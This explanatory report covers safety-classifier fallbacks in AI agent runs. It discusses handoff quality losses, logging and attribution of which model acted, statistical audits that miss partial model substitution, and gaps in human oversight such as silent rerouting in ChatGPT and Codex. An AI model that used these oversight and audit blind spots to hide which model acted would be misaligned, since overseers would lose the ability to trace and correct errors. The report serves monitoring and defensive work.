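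They also tested passing on the history without the first model's reasoning, as happens in a safety fallback. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B completed an average of 28.6% of the remaining subtasks with the full history from Qwen3.5-27B, but 12.5% without the reasoning. With a history from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, removing the reasoning lowered its score from 28.2% to 15.1%. The reasoning can contain intermediate results and checks that appear nowhere else, and examples of how to approach the work.

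Replacing the history with summaries did almost as much damage, leaving scores of 14.7% and 16.9%. In *The Handoff Tax*, by contrast, summaries did fairly little harm to Haiku and Luna. The loss probably depends on how capable the receiving model is, and Qwen3.5-4B is far weaker than any model Anthropic uses as a fallback. Some loss is likely when Opus 4.8 takes over without the earlier reasoning, but not necessarily one this large.

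### How inherited text can mislead

Inherited text may do harm because the receiving model gives it too much weight. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in short conversations. It paired nine models in every combination, with one model handling every turn except the last and the other giving the final reply. It compared the final score with the second model's score when that model handled the whole conversation.

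In one test, the models answered ten questions about a passage that stayed in the conversation throughout, so the final model could check everything against it. Its score still rose or fell by up to about 4 points depending on which model had answered the earlier questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 4.5 points when it followed GPT-5-nano, the weakest model in the test. Khraishi and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers, for example about which person a pronoun refers to, when the model should go back to the passage.

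The other test added formatting and wording rules at each of three turns. Switching models changed the success rate by −8 to +13 points. The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of that gain may come from Sonnet's work, since the score also includes how well the first model followed the earlier rules.

Most combinations made no clear difference. Of the 72 in each test, 16 in one and 18 in the other were significant at the 95% level, compared with about four expected by chance alone. The move from Sonnet 4.5 to Haiku 4.5, the closest match to a safety fallback between Claude models, produced small gains in both tests, but neither was statistically significant.

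Much of the pattern follows a simple formula:

Δ(A→B) ≈ μ + α_A + β_B

Δ(A→B) is the change in B's score when it follows A, and μ is the average change over all pairs. α_A measures how much A's text tends to raise or lower the next model's score, and β_B measures how much B's score tends to change when it follows other models. The formula explains 70% of the variation in the passage test and 74% in the rules test. However, a model's β in one test correlated only weakly with its β in the other (about 0.2), so a fallback model that performs well on inherited conversations may not perform equally well on inherited code.

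A model that takes over a task can also pick up the previous model's habits. In Choi and colleagues' shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned verification more often than Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned verification almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The reverse also happened, so a weaker model can become more careful after reading a stronger model's work. However, a model can mention verification without completing a check, and removing the reasoning from the inherited history weakened the transfer of habits. A fallback model may therefore copy less of the requested model's care than these results suggest.

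### Whether an earlier switch would help

If a bad start does lasting harm, a stronger model should do better when it takes over sooner. *TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) tested this with a method for deciding when a cheap agent should hand over. A separate model reads failed runs and marks the steps where a handoff still looks useful. A small statistical model then learns to predict those steps from warning signs, including repeated or invalid actions.

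In one run of the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the cheap model had to put a clean ladle on a dining table. It kept picking the ladle up and putting it down without washing it. The stronger model took over after action 9 and finished the task in six more actions.

Lei and Huang also checked the recommended handoff point by starting the stronger model from states saved before, at and after it. Only 34 tasks had all four saved states, while 75 had the three later ones.

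| When the stronger model took over | Solved, of 34 tasks | Solved, of 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 actions before the recommended point | 20 | Not tested |
| 3 actions before | 23 | 56 |
| At the recommended point | 21 | 52 |
| 3 actions after | 18 | 47 |

Waiting gradually reduced the chance of recovery, with no single moment at which the task became lost. Recovery was slightly more likely from the states three actions before the recommended point than from the point itself.

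The stronger model had solved all of these tasks when it worked from the beginning, so its 19 to 28 failures on the larger set suggest that the inherited state caused trouble, though some were probably due to chance. When Lei and Huang ran the same strong model three times on another 100 tasks, the outcomes differed on 26.

*The Handoff Tax* shows a similar decline in coding. With the full trajectory, Claude escalations recovered 57% of the gap when the switch came early and 39% when it came late, while recovery for GPT escalations fell from 44% to 30%. For downshifts, a later switch raised Claude's recovery from 35% to 61%, presumably because Opus had done more of the work by then, but GPT's changed little, from 81% to 77%. A safety fallback near the end of a run may therefore do less harm than one at the start, unless the sensitive part is also at the end.

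### How an early error spreads

In a variant of the login example, A looks at a few accounts at step 5 and wrongly writes in a message that every account stores its password in the new format. B takes over at step 17 and reads that sentence. At step 20, B moves the account recovery page to the new password function. At step 25, it writes a test that uses only new-format accounts, and the test passes. Because the summary at step 30 lists all tests as passing, A finishes the job without looking at the accounts again. A week later, people with old accounts can't recover them.

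Researchers have measured parts of this chain.

| Link | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake enters the text or files | A's sentence at step 5 | KC and Budathoki found 10 handoff points, out of 181, where the first model's edits had broken something that worked before |
| The receiver accepts it | B doesn't check the accounts | Khraishi and colleagues measured the pull of earlier answers in short conversations |
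| The receiver builds on it | B changes the recovery page | *The Handoff Tax* and Lei and Huang measured final success from another model's state, without tracing individual mistakes |
| Later checks inherit it | B tests only new-format accounts | Choi and colleagues counted mentions of verification, but not whether new tests repeated an old mistake |

None of these studies followed a single mistake through the whole chain. Researchers could do this by planting a known mistake in the record and counting how often it survives each link.

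The 10 cases of broken code give a first impression of how hard inherited mistakes are to repair. With only the files, Qwen solved the task and repaired the damage in four cases, while Gemma and Devstral did so in none. With the full log, Qwen succeeded in eight cases, and Gemma and Devstral in four each. The log probably helped by showing which tests had failed and what the first model had changed. Ten cases are too few for firm conclusions, and existing tests could detect these mistakes, unlike the one in the login example, which causes no failure until a real user tries an old account.

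KC and Budathoki also told every receiver to treat the earlier agent's notes as unverified and to check important claims, an instruction B doesn't get by default. When they read through the runs, they still found receivers that relied on the earlier agent's interpretation and continued along an unproductive path.

Mistakes in text and mistakes in files need different remedies. If the orchestrator removes A's sentence from the context, B can no longer read it, but the changed recovery page stays wrong until somebody edits it. *The Handoff Tax* kept the files in all four conditions, so it can't show how much harm they caused. Bad edits may partly explain why Opus and Sol did not recover the whole gap even when they never saw the weaker model's trajectory.

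Checks that share an assumption are especially weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one review catches a mistake of this kind 70% of the time. Two independent reviews would both miss it 9% of the time. If the second review relies on the same wrong assumption as the first, it adds nothing, and the mistake gets through 30% of the time. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty failed for this reason. B's test has the same weakness because B based it on A's description of the accounts.

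A model working alone can also build on its own mistakes, and a handoff might even help if B rechecks the accounts. But a safety fallback can make a mistake more persuasive. At step 5, A may have written in its reasoning that it had looked at only three accounts and should check the rest later. B receives A's confident sentence but not that caveat. No experiment has tested this effect, but it could occur whenever a model states caveats in its reasoning but omits them from its messages.

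A has a chance to catch the mistake when it returns at step 30, although self-attribution bias may make it lenient towards a claim it wrote itself. The bug is also harder to trace later, because A made the false statement and B made the faulty change.

### What carries over to safety fallbacks

Safety fallbacks are usually downshifts, from a stronger model to a weaker one, and inherited work helped most in that direction in the coding experiments. When Opus handed over to Haiku with its full trajectory, the pass rate was 11 percentage points higher than Haiku's alone, which is attractive to a team trying to save money. But a team that asked for the stronger model will compare the result with Opus alone, and the handoff's pass rate was about 10 points lower (65.6% instead of 75.8%). For the GPT pair, the loss was about 5 points. The weaker result may still be welcome if the only alternative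 is a refusal that ends the run.

These figures are for particular pairs of models, and the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 may be larger or smaller. There are also reasons to expect a safety fallback to do worse than an ordinary downshift between the same two models.

One difference is whether the receiving model gets the first model's reasoning. In the coding runs of *The Handoff Tax*, it got the reasoning along with everything else. A chat experiment by the same researchers passed on only the visible text, which is closer to what a fallback does. Claude downshifts recovered 31% of the gap on average in the chat experiment, compared with 50% in coding.

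However, the missing reasoning may not be the main cause of that difference. Which model handles the decisive part of the work evidently matters a great deal. The chat tasks revealed their requirements one at a time, so no model could solve a task until the last requirement arrived. The weaker model was in charge at that point in a downshift, while the stronger model was in charge in an escalation, where recovery was 86%.

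This is a problem for safety fallbacks. *The Handoff Tax* set its coding switch points by step count, regardless of what the agent was doing. In the login example, however, B takes over just as the agent has to apply a security notice, which may well be the decisive part of the task. Given how Anthropic picks substitutes, the gap between A and B is probably wider on that step than on coding in general. A false alarm during routine work should matter less.

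No published experiment seems to measure the effect of a safety fallback in the middle of a task. The closest figure is Fable 5's lower pass rate on benchmark tasks with diverted responses, but the classifiers selected those tasks. A fair comparison would run each task three times: with the requested model throughout, with the fallback model throughout, and with the requested model and fallbacks turned on. UK AISI's testing tool could do the third run, since it supports Anthropic's fallback.

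Running the requested model throughout is harder, because the classifiers would stop it. An organisation with reduced restrictions might be able to do it for some cybersecurity tasks. Researchers could also switch models by hand on harmless tasks. According to Anthropic, the API normally drops the earlier model's reasoning then too, so the test would reproduce that loss, but it would not show what happens when flagged content triggers the switch.

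Returning to the requested model is another handoff, this time an escalation. *The Handoff Tax* allowed only one switch per run, so its poor results for escalation may not apply to a model that comes back to a task it began. Choi and colleagues tested repeated switches, with two models alternating over four stretches of work. Whenever the stronger model took over again, they summarised the weaker model's sessions and kept the stronger model's sessions word for word. This method scored higher than passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order, though sometimes by less than a point. When the stronger of the two Qwen models started on shopping tasks, the score rose from 45.6% to 50.3%.

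At step 30 of the login example, the orchestrator summarises everything, so A loses the details of its own first 16 steps as well as B's. Choi and colleagues got better results in 11 of their 16 combinations when they left the stronger model's sessions unsummarised than when they summarised both models' work. A developer could try the same if the context window has room and the retained messages don't contain the material that triggered the classifier.

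Anthropic advises developers who write their own retries to stay on the fallback model for later turns. This avoids a second handoff, but it means the weaker model also does work that no classifier would have stopped the original model from doing. That is probably worthwhile if only two steps remain, but with 200 left, staying on the fallback may hurt the results more than returning to the original model and having it continue from an imperfect record.

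## How orchestrators and logs establish which model acted

The login team has to know which steps model B took before it can ask whether the handoff hurt its code. Anthropic's API reports the serving model in several places, and an orchestrator can save all of them. But some records are missing at certain steps, and one can name the wrong model, so a team that kept only one may misidentify which model acted.

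### What a reply reveals about its author

Four parts of a reply help to identify the model that wrote it:

- The model field gives a single name, that of the model that produced the returned message.
- The fallback block is the marker that names both models at the point where one's output gives way to the other's. It also has a field for the category of the refusal.
- The usage list has an entry for every attempt, with the model's name and the number of tokens it read and wrote. It is also the billing record.
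- The opening event of a streamed reply names a model before any text arrives.

| What happens at the step | Model named in the opening event | Fallback block | Attempts in the usage list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers normally | A | None | A |
| A declines before any output, and B answers | B | At the start | A and B |
| A declines partway through a streamed reply, and B continues | A | Between A's text and B's | A and B |
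| Sticky routing sends the request straight to B | B | None | B |

The fallback block is easy to misread because it marks a refusal. When sticky routing sends a request straight to B, the reply has no fallback block, even though B wrote all of it. Anthropic tells developers to recognise such a reply by the model field and by a usage list that includes B but not the requested model.

When a classifier causes A to decline partway through a stream, the opening event has already named A, so software that reads only that event will list A as the author of text that B finished. The complete usage list arrives at the end of the stream. If the connection breaks before then, the orchestrator may have text from both models but no usage list.

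An entry for a substitute in the usage list proves that the substitute ran, but it may have declined too. When every model declines, the final refusal contains the same kind of entry, so Anthropic's sample code also checks why the reply ended. An orchestrator that compares names as plain text could also mistake a model's short name and full identifier for two models, because the fallback block repeats whatever name the developer used for the requested model but gives the substitute's full identifier.

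A retry that developers write themselves leaves less evidence of the handoff. The orchestrator sends a second request that names B, and B answers it, so the requested model and the serving model match. The handoff is visible later only if the orchestrator also recorded A as the intended model for that step.

Older logs may need to be read differently, because in June 2026 Anthropic's streams did not mark a switch that happened before any output, but by late November they did. The sample block in the June guide by Bricken and colleagues also lacks the field that gives the reason for a switch. A team that counted blocks in its streams throughout this period could see its fallback count rise even if the classifiers had not changed. Bricken and colleagues already advised developers to rely on the usage list, which works under both versions.

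OpenAI's Codex is an orchestrator that checks for a model switch while it runs. Matin (2026), in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*, describes a change to its code from February 2026, when some flagged requests went to GPT-5.2. Codex compares the requested model name with the name the server reports, including any change mid-stream. If they differ, it issues one warning per turn, which reveals a switch but doesn't show how many steps it affected when a turn contains several. One Codex interface presents this warning as a user message that begins with "Warning:", so an investigator shouldn't assume that a person wrote every user message in such a log.

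### Three logs of the same run

In the 40-step login example, A served steps 1 to 16 and 30 to 40, and B served steps 17 to 29. Suppose the classifier stopped A at step 17 before A had written anything, and three developers each built a log from the same replies.

| Method | Steps listed under A | Steps listed under B | Steps with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the requested model | 40 | 0 | 13 |
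| Count fallback blocks | 39 | 1 | 12 |
| Read the usage list | 27 | 13 | 0 |

The orchestrator requested A every time, so a log of requests doesn't show B. Counting blocks reveals the refusal at step 17 but misses the next 12 steps, which went to B because of sticky routing. The usage list includes B at all 13 steps.

A fourth developer might know about sticky routing and assume that B kept handling the requests after the block. This developer's log would list B for all 24 steps from 17 to 40, and 11 of those entries would be wrong. A's return at step 30 produces no block because no model declined that request.

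The opening events would give the right total here. But if the classifier had stopped A partway through a streamed reply at step 17, that step's opening event would have listed A, and the count for B would have been 12.

These mistakes can lead the team to correct the wrong model. If the faulty line dates from step 20, the request log and the block count both point to A. The team might then rewrite A's instructions, or stop using A for login code, because of an edit that B made.

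### Recording each step correctly

An orchestrator can avoid these errors with a fairly short procedure:

1. Give each agent and subagent its own identifier, and record which step of the parent started each subagent.
2. Before each request, record the agent, the step number, the model the team wants and whether the request includes a fallback instruction.
3. When the reply ends, save the model field, any fallback blocks, the whole usage list and the reason the reply ended.
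4. Work out the serving model. After a final refusal, list no serving model. Otherwise, use the substitute named in the usage list, or the model field if the list has no substitute. If a fallback block separates two stretches of output, record both authors.
5. Link each tool call to the step and model that requested it, and record which files changed while the tool ran.
6. Store the log outside the conversation, where compaction can't shorten it.

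Each subagent needs the same record as the main agent, since the parent's log would show only that a report arrived.

Tracking file changes probably takes the most work. Agents often change files by running commands as well as with an editing tool, so the orchestrator has to compare the project before and after each call. If it saves every difference as a separate entry in the project's change history, an investigator can trace a faulty line to the step that last changed it, and then to the model. This method fails when two subagents edit the same folder at once, unless each has its own copy.

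Claude Code can supply part of this trail. According to Anthropic, when the right tracing option is on, a command's own records appear under the record of the tool call that launched it, so an investigator can connect a script's activity to a particular tool call.

The separate log matters most for tool calls from an interrupted reply. If the orchestrator carries out an edit for model A at step 17 just before the classifier stops A, the call disappears from the conversation, and the log may be the only evidence that A made the edit.

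Anthropic also suggests counting both refusals and replies from a substitute model, and raising an alert when the two totals diverge. Sticky routing makes the totals hard to compare, since one refusal at step 17 leads to 13 replies from B. If a subagent received a refusal and had no fallback, the extra replies could hide that refusal in the totals. Checking whether each refusal got its own substitute reply would avoid this.

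### Inspect and mixed benchmark scores

Inspect, UK AISI's testing tool, does much of this automatically. It stores the names of the requested and serving models, the number of requests the substitute handled, and Anthropic's usage list. According to UK AISI, replies that came through sticky routing get the same kind of record, but with an empty list of handoffs. Inspect would therefore find all 13 of B's steps and could distinguish step 17, where a classifier stopped A, from the other 12.

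It also shows the total number of fallbacks for each test task in its log viewer. That total includes fallbacks by subagents and by any models that grade the work, so a task can show a fallback even if the agent under test never switched models. A researcher has to open the individual records to find out whether the agent itself switched.

UK AISI provides a sample program that searches logs for fallbacks and reports, for each one, that the requested model "refused this request". For the login run it would return 13 results, but this explanation would be true only for step 17. At the other steps, sticky routing bypassed A.

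Turning on fallbacks changes what a benchmark score measures. Suppose an agent using model A attempts 100 tasks. On 80 tasks, no classifier intervenes, and the agent solves 60. On the other 20, model B takes over at some point, and the agent solves 8.

| How the researchers score the run | Score |
|---|---|
| All tasks, with fallbacks on | 68% |
| All tasks, with fallbacks off and every refusal ending in failure | 60% |
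| Only the tasks with no intervention | 75% |

None of these scores measures how well A would do on all 100 tasks. The 68% includes work by B. In the 60%, a refusal counts as a lack of ability, and UK AISI warns that a zero from a refusal looks the same as a genuine failure. The 75% leaves out the tasks that the classifiers selected. Fable 5's 22.0% on Agents' Last Exam is a mixture like the 68%.

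The mixed score is useful to a customer who plans to run the same product with the same fallbacks. It is poorly suited to comparing model A with another company's model, and it can change when the provider adjusts a classifier, even if A stays the same. Researchers can make the score easier to interpret by publishing the share of tasks that had a fallback and separate scores for tasks with and without one. The score for tasks with a fallback would still be mixed, because A may have done most of the steps in them.

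Inspect can also mark a task as an error when it ends in a refusal, which keeps refusals from being counted as ordinary failures. By default, the first such error stops the whole test, so researchers who want the remaining results also have to change that setting.

### OpenTelemetry's two model fields

Many companies record their software's activity with OpenTelemetry, a standard that works across vendors. It stores each operation, such as one call to a model, in a record called a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one field for the requested model and another for the model that generated the response. For a vendor's model, the response field must contain the exact name of the model used.

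The standard requires software to record the requested model whenever it is available, but recording the responding model is only "Recommended", so a log can follow the standard and still omit it. The standard also builds each span's title from the requested model. In the login run, all 40 spans would have A in their titles, so a dashboard that groups calls by title would show 40 calls to A, even if 13 of those spans recorded B as the responding model.

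Companies that handle many requests often keep only some of their spans. OpenTelemetry suggests recording the requested model when a span begins, so that software can use it to decide whether to keep the span. The responding model isn't known yet, so a system that decides at the start can't select all the spans in which a fallback model responded.

The responding model field also holds only one name, so it can't record both models when A starts a reply and B finishes it. The standard's list of fields for a model call doesn't include one for the reason for a switch. Developers can add custom fields for both, but other tools may not recognise them. This version of the standard was still in development, and the conventions now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, so the current wording may differ.

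### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even if the log correctly records that B served step 20, the bug may have come from somewhere else. Researchers who study failure attribution try to identify which agent and which step caused a run to fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When dataset from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, they choose the earliest.

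Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the failures, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked language models to find the same errors by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it and choosing the half that contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. For the only system designed by hand, the highest accuracy for the step was 8.77%.

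Better logs make it easier to identify which agent and step caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with the full input to every step, which Who&When lacks. Their main method identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Step accuracy rose to 33.3% when the method could also rerun parts of a task to test possible causes of the failure.

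These two groups would not always blame the same step. In the variant of the login example where A wrongly writes at step 5 that every account uses the new password format, correcting that sentence would probably have prevented the bug, so under Zhang and colleagues' definition A made the decisive error at step 5. Chen and colleagues consider whether a later step was supposed to catch the mistake. If B's test at step 25 was, they would place the failure there, when B was in charge. Even with a perfect log, a team therefore has to choose a definition before it can blame a model.

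*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three broad categories: system design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the result. The dataset contains 1,642 runs, and the experts who applied the taxonomy agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some effects of a handoff would fit these categories, but the taxonomy does not identify which model acted.

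*MASIF* (2026) searches 1,828 runs, including 1,048 from the MAST dataset, for problems within them, which it calls implicit failures. A language model labelled all the runs. Two people checked 45 of them and found 21 problems that the model had missed, only five of which both people found independently.

None of this work appears to cover unannounced model changes. All the automatically generated systems in Who&When use the same version of GPT-4o. Cemri and colleagues list one model for each configuration, and *MASIF* does the same for the configurations it describes. Chen and colleagues record the agent's name at every step, but their published list of fields doesn't include the serving model.

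The usual measure of success also doesn't suit a handoff. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. The login run has only one agent, so naming it is trivial and doesn't distinguish model A from model B. Naming the right step would identify the model if the team has a log of which model served each step. A near miss might be enough, since picking step 22 instead of step 20 would still lead to B, but near steps 17 and 30 an error of one step could put the blame on the wrong model.

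The reruns that Chen and colleagues used could also test whether the handoff itself mattered. An investigator could restore the files and conversation from just before step 20, have each model run the step 20 times, and count the wrong edits. If B made the wrong edit 12 times and A 11 times, the change of model would explain little, and the false sentence from step 5 would be a more likely cause. However, the classifier might stop A again during the test.

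### Testing an API from outside

All these logs depend on the provider reporting the right name. Researchers have also studied whether a customer can check that name from the model's output alone. Most of this work concerns companies that sell access to open-weight models and might secretly substitute a cheaper one, which is a more adversarial situation than a disclosed safety fallback.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The customer collects replies from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts, and measures the distance between them:

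MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the trusted copy, y and y′ are replies from the API, k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, and E is the average. If the same model wrote all the replies, they should match across the two samples about as often as within each one, so the distance should be close to zero. The customer then works out how often a distance as large as the observed one would arise by chance.

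With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against altered versions of a model, such as compressed ones. Its power against a complete swap to a different model was 100% in most cases but only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 produced different text from the original models.

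Mixing two models makes detection much harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran this kind of test on replies that came partly from a compressed version of the model. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the replies, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. Asking the models about their own size or compression produced reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

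The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one API reply per prompt. For each prompt, the auditor generates many replies, typically 100, on a trusted local copy of the model and ranks the API's reply among them by how predictable its words are. If the models are the same, the ranks across prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. This test did better than the one by Gao and colleagues when a provider mixed models. Its prompts can also look like ordinary use, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise an audit.

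*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with another difficulty. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. These settings tend to shift all the replies together, while a partial substitution adds individual replies that look odd. The method gives each reply a score:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

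s_t measures how unlikely token t is under the claimed model, H_t is the expected value of s_t at that point, and σ_t² is its variance. The method chooses the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than normal variation in the claimed model's replies should produce.

With 200 requests and a substitute answering 10% of them, the test's power, or chance of detecting the substitute, was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. In the hardest of the four main comparisons, power was 33%, and it fell to 9% when the substitute answered only 5% of requests. One older release of the same model went undetected in a setting that imitates ordinary use, even with 400 requests. The tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, adapted to allow for honest differences in settings, had no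 power in the main comparison.

A single switched turn is far below these limits. A 10% share of 200 requests is about 20 replies from the substitute, while one switched turn adds at most one odd reply. *API-TAIL* calls partial substitution "invisible in any single response", since the claimed model could have produced much of the same text. B's 13 steps are a larger share, about a third of the login run, but these tests assume independent samples, and the run's 40 replies depend on one another and respond to different contexts.

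Because a safety fallback starts only when a prompt triggers the classifier, an auditor who sends harmless prompts will mostly get replies from A and may conclude that the service always uses A. Zhu and colleagues allow for a provider whose choice of model depends on the prompt, and a safety fallback works this way for an openly stated reason. To detect it, the auditor would have to include prompts that trigger the classifier. Resending step 17 might not show which model acted the first time either, because the server chooses a model for each request and may choose a different one.

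The tests by Zhu and colleagues and in *API-TAIL* also need a local copy of the claimed model, which customers can't get for Claude. The method of Gao and colleagues can instead compare an API's output with its own earlier output, so a customer could use it to check whether a service has changed under the same name. It might also have detected the safeguard Fable 5 launched with, which weakened some answers without changing the model's name, but only if the test prompts had triggered the safeguard.

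Checking a single reply requires different evidence. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes these statistical tests from checks that use the same random seed as the original reply. With the seed and the model's weights, a verifier could regenerate the reply and compare the two closely. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted hardware, a protected area of a processor that can prove which software and model it is running. In their test with a small Llama model, using it reduced total output by less than 3% when the server was busy. However, the provider has to adopt this hardware. For a run with fallbacks, the provider would also have to attach a proof to every reply, because proof that a server runs A does not establish that A answered step 17.

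## How human overseers notice a switch and what they can do about it

With a good log, an investigator can work out a week later which model took each step, but the supervisor needs to know while there is still time to check the login code or stop the agent. In September 2025 and again in February 2026, users of OpenAI's products had to find out for themselves that the model had changed.

### ChatGPT's safety routing in September 2025

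OpenAI had announced such a policy in advance. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) describes a plan to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI's stated reason was that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that an investigation posted on X on 27 September used telemetry, technical data about the app's activity, to show that ChatGPT was sending some messages to a model named gpt-5-chat-safety. OpenAI had not documented a model by that name. The Decoder reports that users got no notice of the switch, which also happened for harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona. Users also found a second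 model name, apparently for prompts about possibly illegal matters. These details come from users' own tests.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied a day after the investigation appeared. He confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system for sensitive and emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that the system chose a model for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". He didn't promise to notify users when a switch happened or to let them turn the routing off. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that subscribers couldn't disable it, and quotes one who called the model picker "basically UI theater".

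Naming the model on request is of limited use, because the user has to suspect a switch before asking. Since each message was routed separately, the model that answered the question could also be different from the one that wrote the suspicious reply. A user might get a truthful answer from GPT-4o and wrongly conclude that GPT-4o had written the previous reply.

This episode only loosely resembles a fallback in an agent run, because it happened in a chat product and the substitute was not clearly a weaker model. But chat users are well placed to notice a change, since they usually read each reply as it arrives. If identifying the substitute required technical data even in chat, a supervisor who sees only an agent's final report has a much harder job.

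### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

The Codex episode is closer to the login example because the substitute was a less capable model and the work was programming. In a Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user who had been working with Codex since the morning of 12 February reports that it became much slower in the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The user turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 in the model field of a finished reply. This is one person's report, but it fits the rerouting OpenAI described in its system card.

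The user became suspicious because of the agent's behaviour and then confirmed the suspicion with a log. Behaviour alone would have been poor evidence, because the requested model could also have been slow when running normally. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained that the new model was about three times slower than the 5.2 version of Codex.

The Hacker News user later wrote that the rerouting had returned despite a completed identity check, and that the difference was now easy to notice. The user may be right, but people can count only the switches they catch. As an invented example, suppose the model changes in 15% of a person's runs, and the person suspects a change in 60% of those runs and in 40% of the others. Only about 21% of the suspicions would be correct, and the person would still miss 40% of the changes. To measure how well people detect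 a switch, researchers would have to change the model at random and ask people about both the runs in which it changed and the runs in which it didn't.

OpenAI soon made the rerouting visible. A post in the same forum thread, which appears to quote the company, mentions a plan to add notifications to every version of Codex. The warning that Matin added to the code on 16 February also directs users to the identity check and to an explanation of the safeguards. A day later, Rao (2026) changed *codex-protocol* to include a separate notification that other software can display in its own way. The change, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, gives the notification five fields: the old model, the new model, the reason, the conversation thread and the turn. At first, the only available reason was high-risk cybersecurity activity, but Rao designed the notification to cover other causes later,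 such as a capacity shortage.

A visible warning can still give the user little to act on. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes a warning that did not identify the prompt that triggered it. The user was doing ordinary software development and didn't know what to change. The post lists authentication, which the login team's agent is working on, among the standard features many developers build. According to Vaughan, repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests. That account's user would presumably get the same warning on every turn, even turns unrelated to security.

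### Anthropic's notices and pause setting

In June 2026, Anthropic faced a dispute over the visibility of a safeguard that weakened some of Fable 5's answers on building advanced AI models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that critics learned of the safeguard from a 319-page safety document. The day after the launch, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that its API would return a reason for each refusal. It also apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Some critics objected to the restriction itself, which Anthropic kept.

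Anthropic's apps currently show a notice and label the reply when they fall back to another model. The model picker then stays on the fallback model, so a user who missed the notice can still see later which model is in use.

Anthropic's web, mobile and desktop apps also offer Claude Code's option to pause instead of switching models. Users of these apps get it by turning off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged". On the API, the developer has to build any notice or pause.

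If a user switches back to the original model while the flagged request is still in the conversation, the same safeguard may stop that model again. Anthropic advises editing the previous message before retrying, which often helps in a chat. In an agent run, though, the trigger may be a file or a search result, so editing the user's message may not remove it.

### Why a notice may not lead to awareness

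Notices work best for someone who is watching the screen, but many agent products let people do something else. For projects with a change history, OpenAI's March 2026 *Codex* documentation recommends letting Codex read and edit files and run commands inside the project without asking. Codex asks for approval when it needs network access or needs to edit files outside the project. A supervisor might therefore have no reason to look at the screen between step 1 and step 40 of the login run.

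Codex can also run scheduled tasks, called automations, in the background, without asking for approval if the organisation's rules allow it. When a run finds something, the result goes to an inbox. When it has nothing to report, Codex archives the run automatically. This is a sensible way to reduce clutter, but it could hide mistakes after a downshift. Suppose a weaker model takes over a nightly search of the login code for security flaws and misses one that the requested model would have found. Codex would archive the run, and few people would see a notice attached to it, even though an empty result is the one a supervisor has most reason to question.

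OpenAI advises users to review the first few outputs of a new automation closely. Most people will probably pay less attention once those outputs have gone well. If the first fallback happens in the thirtieth run, the supervisor's trust is based on 29 runs by a different model. Users in Yan's study of coding agents similarly relied on past behaviour.

Subagents divide the supervisor's attention further. Codex's desktop app lets a person run several threads at once and switch between them. If each agent has its own conversation, a supervisor reading one won't see a notice in another. A supervisor who reads only the parent agent's combined report may see none of the notices.

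The notice also appears many steps before the decisions it should affect. In the login run, the model changes at step 17, and the supervisor may decide after step 40 whether to publish the code. By then, 23 more steps have pushed the notice up the screen, and the most recent ones are correctly labeled as A's.

### Four ways to handle a switch

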